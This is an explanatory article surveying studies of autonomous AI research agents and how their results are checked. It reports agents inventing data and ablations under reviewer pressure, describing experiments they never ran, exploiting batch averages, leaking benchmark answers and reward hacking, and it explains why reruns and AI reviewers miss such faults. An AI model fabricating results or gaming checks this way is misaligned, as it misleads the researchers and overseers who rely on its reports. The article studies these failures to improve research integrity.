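Without the pressure, agents invented data just as often, but they nearly always disclosed it. According to the paper, every model invented data in all the tasks with missing data, but in these repeated runs agents did so only 57% of the time. The pressure reduced disclosure in each of the three rounds, so the effect is unlikely to be chance.

Research loops often apply similar pressure. The first AI Scientist made up ablation tables when its prompt called for ablations in every paper, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to submit a paper whatever they found. Letting an agent report that it has no result, and telling it that this is acceptable, should make its reports more honest, but it may not stop the agent from filling gaps in the data.

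### Experiments that never took place

Feedback from a reviewer can create the same pressure. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that takes a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes a new paper. The system builds on the second AI Scientist and uses Claude Code for programming and writing. Before finishing a paper, it revises the text in response to an AI reviewer.

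During development, the reviewer sometimes criticized a paper for having too few ablations. The writing agent often then invented some, and the reviewer, which saw only the text, gave the paper a higher score.

Miyai and colleagues told the agent not to invent data or results, but it still tended to do so. Giving it a structured summary of every experiment that clearly described the settings and outcomes worked better. Software also converted the ablation results directly into tables, which greatly reduced copying errors.

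These changes did not completely solve the problem. The researchers compared three finished papers with the code and results, and found that two described additional experiments the system never ran. The false descriptions were in the analysis of side questions, where a reader is less likely to notice them than in the main results. The papers also overinterpreted some figures. None of the three cited a nonexistent paper or used a method that leaked test data.

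The researchers chose these three papers as the best of 18. An AI reviewer called DeepReviewer gave them an average of 5.75 out of 10, compared with 2.75 for papers by the second AI Scientist. Some of the rejected papers scored even higher but turned out to contain more false numbers and claims, so choosing by review score would have selected less accurate papers.

The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected for MLR-Bench, a benchmark from the same year. A similar share of papers in *Into the Unknown*, 84%, failed the integrity gate, but the two figures measure different things. The MLR-Bench figure can include results that are invalid but not fabricated, and a paper can fail the integrity gate for misstating the number of seeds.

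Some false results match the logs exactly. The Jr. AI Scientist tried to improve a method for detecting pictures that belong to none of a list of known categories. The test program supplies the pictures in batches, each containing either only known or only unknown categories. The coding agent repeatedly adjusted the method's scores using averages over the whole batch. Performance improved because those averages reveal which type of batch it is, which they would not do if the batches were mixed. A checker that traces numbers to their source would pass such a result, because the program did produce it.

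## Checking results by running the code again

A reviewer has to read the code or run a changed version of it to find a fault like the Jr. AI Scientist's use of batch averages. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, describes 936 agents that reviewed one another's work, sometimes with the code and sometimes from the text alone.

### One archive for 936 agents

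*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the design and main results of the twelve-week experiment, which grew from one laboratory to five and then 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, and were supposed to leave all coding, debugging and writing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments trained or examined open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters, but Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, also mentions solar physics and checks of medical studies.

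The agents wrote 936 studies, with code and data. A ledger links 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. Readers can look up the source of these numbers in the ledger, whereas Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker has to infer a number's source from the words around it.

The shared server makes one agent's results part of another agent's record. Schmidgall had worked on an earlier server of this kind, *AgentRxiv* (2025). There, an agent laboratory searches for relevant papers by other laboratories' agents and can build its next project on them. The other laboratories can read its own paper as soon as it is uploaded.

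In the 936-agent study, this access did not lead to long chains of work. According to Maier, citation chains were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. In controlled trials, agents that saw each other's scores converged on an idea that scored well early, and they explored less. When the scorer is noisy, that early score may be due to luck, and many agents then run experiments on variations of an ordinary idea.

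The rules for giving credit also affected the record. Once negative results received the same credit as positive ones, agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 publicly corrected their own claims before the studies came out. They made 32 corrections in total, often within hours of posting the claim. Nobody knows how many errors they missed, so these counts don't show what share of errors agents catch.

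### Reviewers with and without the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Some of its referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which stated the limitation openly. They therefore judged 17 of the 32 drafts correctly, when guessing would give about 16. The agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

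Their criticisms were still useful as suggestions for what to test. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the studies' data:

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

About half of the major criticisms were therefore fatal. Without running the scripts, an editor who rejected every study with a major criticism and ignored minor criticisms would reject many sound studies and miss some fatal flaws.

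Reading the code can also be enough to find a serious fault. When the referees stopped because the journal had run out of credit with its model provider, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each. In one, a program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

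The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent audited its own submission. The agent found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

### Reproducing a number and confirming a finding

Reproducing a number means getting it again from the same code and data, while confirming a finding means testing it in a way that would probably give a different result if the finding were false. Anyone who reran the withdrawn paper's program with the leaked answers still in place should have got about 91.7% again, but testing the paper's finding that the method worked required removing the leak.

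The method might still have a small real effect that the corrected experiment, with its accuracy of 64.6%, was too weak to detect. To find out, the agent would need to test the method on more questions, none of which it had used to develop it.

Other agents in the study checked the main findings by recalculating them from the saved output files, and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the numbers weren't invented or miscopied. But this check cannot reveal a leak that affected the saved outputs. Rerunning the program with new seeds, as the second AI Scientist does, would also miss the leak.

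A similar limit applies to an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which altered some of an agent's claims and asked an auditor to find the false ones in the trace. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the F1 score was 0.965, where 1 means finding every false claim and flagging no true ones. The auditor can clearly compare a claim with the record, but a false claim that came from a faulty experiment would agree with the record.

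*VeriLoop* (2026) combines fixed checks with a language model that reads the project's files. Its test included 16 projects, seven of which had defects. The fixed checks alone blocked five of the seven, one of them only incidentally. With the language model added, the system caught all seven and approved all nine sound projects. Because the test included only seven defective projects, the true detection rate could be as low as about 60%. The researchers haven't measured how many defects the system catches in new projects.

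A correct result can also come with a false claim about its importance. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent that looked for an open problem with an exactly checkable record and tried to beat that record. In its first autonomous run, the agent would have claimed to beat the record of 215 with a code that was already public, but a separate audit caught the mistake. The agent had written its own checker from the problem statement, and a checker of this kind cannot show whether someone else has already found the same result. The run took 1 hour 42 minutes, cost $9.86, and produced no new result.

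### Careful numbers and few new ideas

The 936 agents were worse at interpreting results than at checking them. In 68% of 552 abstracts with null results, they treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. The agent in Kirgis and colleagues' alarm project made a similar mistake by drawing a general conclusion from six failed ideas. The 936 agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions.

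Some agents mistook technical faults for findings. One plot showed a "collapse" of self-improvement that was actually thousands of rate-limit errors, which a model provider returns when a program sends too many requests. The ledger would still link each point on such a plot to a genuine output file.

To compare the work with human research, Ahmad and colleagues removed the author information from 202 agent studies and a matched set of human preprints. Two Gemini models then rated the texts on a ten-point scale:

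| Quality | Agents' score minus humans' score |
|---|---|
| Claims match the strength of the evidence | +2.08 |
| Rigour of the experiments | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans'. Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. So the process probably mattered more than whether an agent did the work.

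The ratings deserve some caution because the judges saw only text. The researchers tested 21 text-only judge configurations, and all of them failed a simple check involving text with its words scrambled.

A second comparison, which relied less on general impressions, covered continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without losing old ones. The researchers compared the agents' 125 core studies on this topic, their largest, with 166 papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A fix beat the strongest baseline in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built and proposed no solution.

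This comparison exaggerates the difference in ability, because conferences select papers for novelty and for beating baselines, while the agents' server published negative results on equal terms with positive ones. But selection can't easily explain why, when agents and humans had asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

### ScientistTwo's loop and memory

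Google's *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) starts where those agents usually stopped, with a known weakness that needs a better method. The system takes a published machine-learning paper and its code and tries to beat the paper's method. The team tested it on 107 papers accepted at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference.

One agent lists the published method's limitations, and another proposes ideas to address them. The software ranks the ideas by novelty and tries the highest-ranked ones first. For each idea, a coding agent modifies the original program and runs it on part of the benchmark. A critic agent compares the result with the original method's, then drops the idea, approves it, or sends it back for more tuning. Approved ideas go on to the full benchmark, where a similar critic judges them.

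The record of round $k$ is a set of execution traces:

$$\mathcal{R}_k = \{(h,\; E_h,\; C_h,\; d_h,\; r_h) : h \in \mathcal{H}_k\}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_k$ is the set of ideas tried in that round. For each idea $h$, the trace holds the results $E_h$, the code $C_h$, the critic's verdict $d_h$ and its feedback $r_h$. Before the next round, an agent reads the traces of all earlier rounds, including the failures, and proposes improved ideas. The system also tries some of the original ideas it has not yet tested, to avoid searching only near early successes. Unlike FunSearch's database, this memory keeps failures and written feedback, but this also means a critic's mistaken verdict can influence later ideas.

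Once enough ideas have succeeded, another agent picks the best, and the system runs ablations. If the ablations suggest a simpler or better version, that version replaces the old one only if its results are better. The system then writes a paper, has an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer criticise it, and runs extra experiments in response. A paper takes about two and a half days and costs $3,765 on average.

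### Eighty-six of 107

Nam and colleagues report that the system improved on the published method for 86 of the 107 problems. The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains raise the average. To calculate the gains, they had Gemini 3.6 Flash read the main results tables ten times and averaged its answers.

Part of the reported gain may be selection inflation, since the system picks the idea that scores best on the benchmark. Using several datasets and metrics makes the choice less likely to depend on one lucky score, but doesn't remove the bias.

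One example is DynaSpec-RAG, which improves forecasts by adding information from similar past data. Across seven datasets, it had 2.5% lower average squared error than the best earlier method in the table, but only 0.2% lower average absolute error. Nam and colleagues report that it also worked on datasets from other fields without retraining, which is better evidence than another run on the original seven.

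The ScientistTwo paper argues that its system finds new methods, whereas an earlier system, AutoSOTA, mostly changes settings. AutoSOTA edited at most a few lines for each of the five ICLR papers. Yet on the four that ScientistTwo also improved, AutoSOTA's median gain was 5.0% and ScientistTwo's was 2.2%. Four papers are too few to rank the systems, but a new method won't necessarily improve results more than a small edit.

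The papers also did well with AI reviewers. ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of them, and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the system had not used for revision, accepted 72.1%. For the 49 papers that started from ICML problems, a second round of revisions raised ScholarPeer's average score from 6.9 to 7.6, while Stanford's fell from 5.8 to 5.7. The second round seems to have mainly tailored the papers to ScholarPeer.

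Nine human reviewers read 33 of the papers and rated them about equal overall to the accepted papers written by humans. They rated them slightly weaker on method and stronger on the range of experiments. These ratings are more informative than the AI reviewers' scores.

### Four integrity audits

Nam and colleagues then audited the 49 ICML-based papers, so the published audit results don't cover the other 37 of the 86 successes. One check reran the code and compared the scores with those in the paper. Another looked for code that broke the task's rules, including reward hacking. A third looked for invented references, and a fourth for differences between the method in the paper and the one in the code.

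The system includes three correction agents, one each for rule violations, references and mismatches between paper and code. The table compares the results without these agents and with all three:

| Audit result | Without correction agents | With all three |
|---|---|---|
| Papers whose scores the rerun reproduced | 50 of 50 | 49 of 49 |
| Projects that broke the task's rules | 1 of 50 | 0 of 49 |
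| Invented references | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| Papers that described the code correctly | 39 of 50 | 49 of 49 |

When the system ran without the correction agents, one project contained reward hacking. Its scores reproduced as reliably as those of all the other projects, so rerunning the code could not reveal the problem. The agent that checks for rule violations filtered this project out, which reduced the total to 49.

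The audit protocol came from *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which describes an earlier Google system. Several people, including Yoon, co-wrote both papers. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) calls the audit "an automated protocol", and Nam and colleagues name no outside auditor. Since the correction agents look for the same faults as three of the four audits, a perfect result partly shows that the system can satisfy its own checks. The corrections are still useful, because a paper with no invented references is better regardless of who checked it.

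The writing agent usually fixes a mismatch between paper and code by changing the method section to match the code. This makes the paper more accurate but doesn't improve the experiment, which may still be poor. Comparing the paper with the code also doesn't test whether a gain holds on new data, how much of it comes from choosing the best of many ideas, or whether the published method was tuned as much as the new one.

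The audits also don't test whether the problem was worth solving. People had already chosen the problems, benchmarks and metrics, and conference reviewers had accepted the papers that introduced them. ScientistTwo was therefore given many of the decisions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to make themselves.

An outside group could test some of the claims by choosing new datasets after the system has finished, tuning the old and new methods equally, and running both on those datasets with several seeds. The gain could disappear in this test even if rerunning the original code reproduces the original score exactly.

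### When agents cite other agents

Nam and colleagues also let ScientistTwo build on its own results. It improved a published method for splitting text into tokens by 10.9%, then improved its own version by 9.6% and the version after that by 8.2%. If an early result in such a chain is wrong, later work builds on the error. On a shared server, other agents can also pick up the error.

Agents can share errors even without reading each other's work. Maier reports that many of the 936 agents had the same blind spots because they ran on the same model families. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time, but if they share a blind spot, all three could miss it as much as 30% of the time. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes a protein-design team that found a separate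 reviewer agent helpful but, for this reason, not fully reliable. MoltJournal, another project in the same issue, draws its review panels from different model families where possible.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) also warns of ghost evidence accumulation, in which several systems read the same biased literature and partly support the same false claim, and later systems cite their outputs as if they were independent. In a related problem, replication laundering, one system cites an AI-generated claim, and that citation is then treated as confirmation of the claim even though no new experiment was run.

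Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a positive result is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, one positive study raises the probability to 56%, and three independent ones raise it to 97%. If two of the three only repeat what the first one reported, the probability should stay at 56%, but an agent that counts citations may act as if it were 97%.

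Chauhan's position paper presents replication laundering as a risk that follows from how these systems work, but gives no direct evidence that it has happened. The shallow citation chains among the 936 agents suggest that long chains of borrowed claims were not yet common there. Short chains may still have occurred, and one false study that many others cite directly could do as much damage as a long chain.

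The literature that agents start from is already biased. Chauhan measures this with the null result gap, the share of claims that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, the estimate is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan then multiplies rough guesses for the biases from retrieval, writing and automated review (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) to get an amplification of about 2.2. This product only illustrates how biases can compound.

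This bias can't be as large in the 936 agents' archive. If 22.6% of its studies report success, the null result gap can't exceed 0.226 even if every success is false. But an agent that reads the many null results may make the opposite error and avoid a good idea because an earlier study was too small to detect its effect. Chauhan's proposed database of null results would record effect sizes and confidence intervals, so a later agent could see how strong the evidence against an idea was.

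A correction also has to reach everyone who has already used the claim. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other concerns. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. That model is old, but a newer one would also need access to the retraction notice. When a study on a shared server is withdrawn, the software could add a notice to every study that cites it and prompt each citing study's author to rerun any work that depended on it.

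Chauhan also wants developers to disclose whether generated papers can enter the literature that their agents search. In the paper's example disclosure, generated reports stay out until a person has audited them. The 936 agents produced an average of 78 studies a week, so people would have had to audit about 11 a day to keep up.
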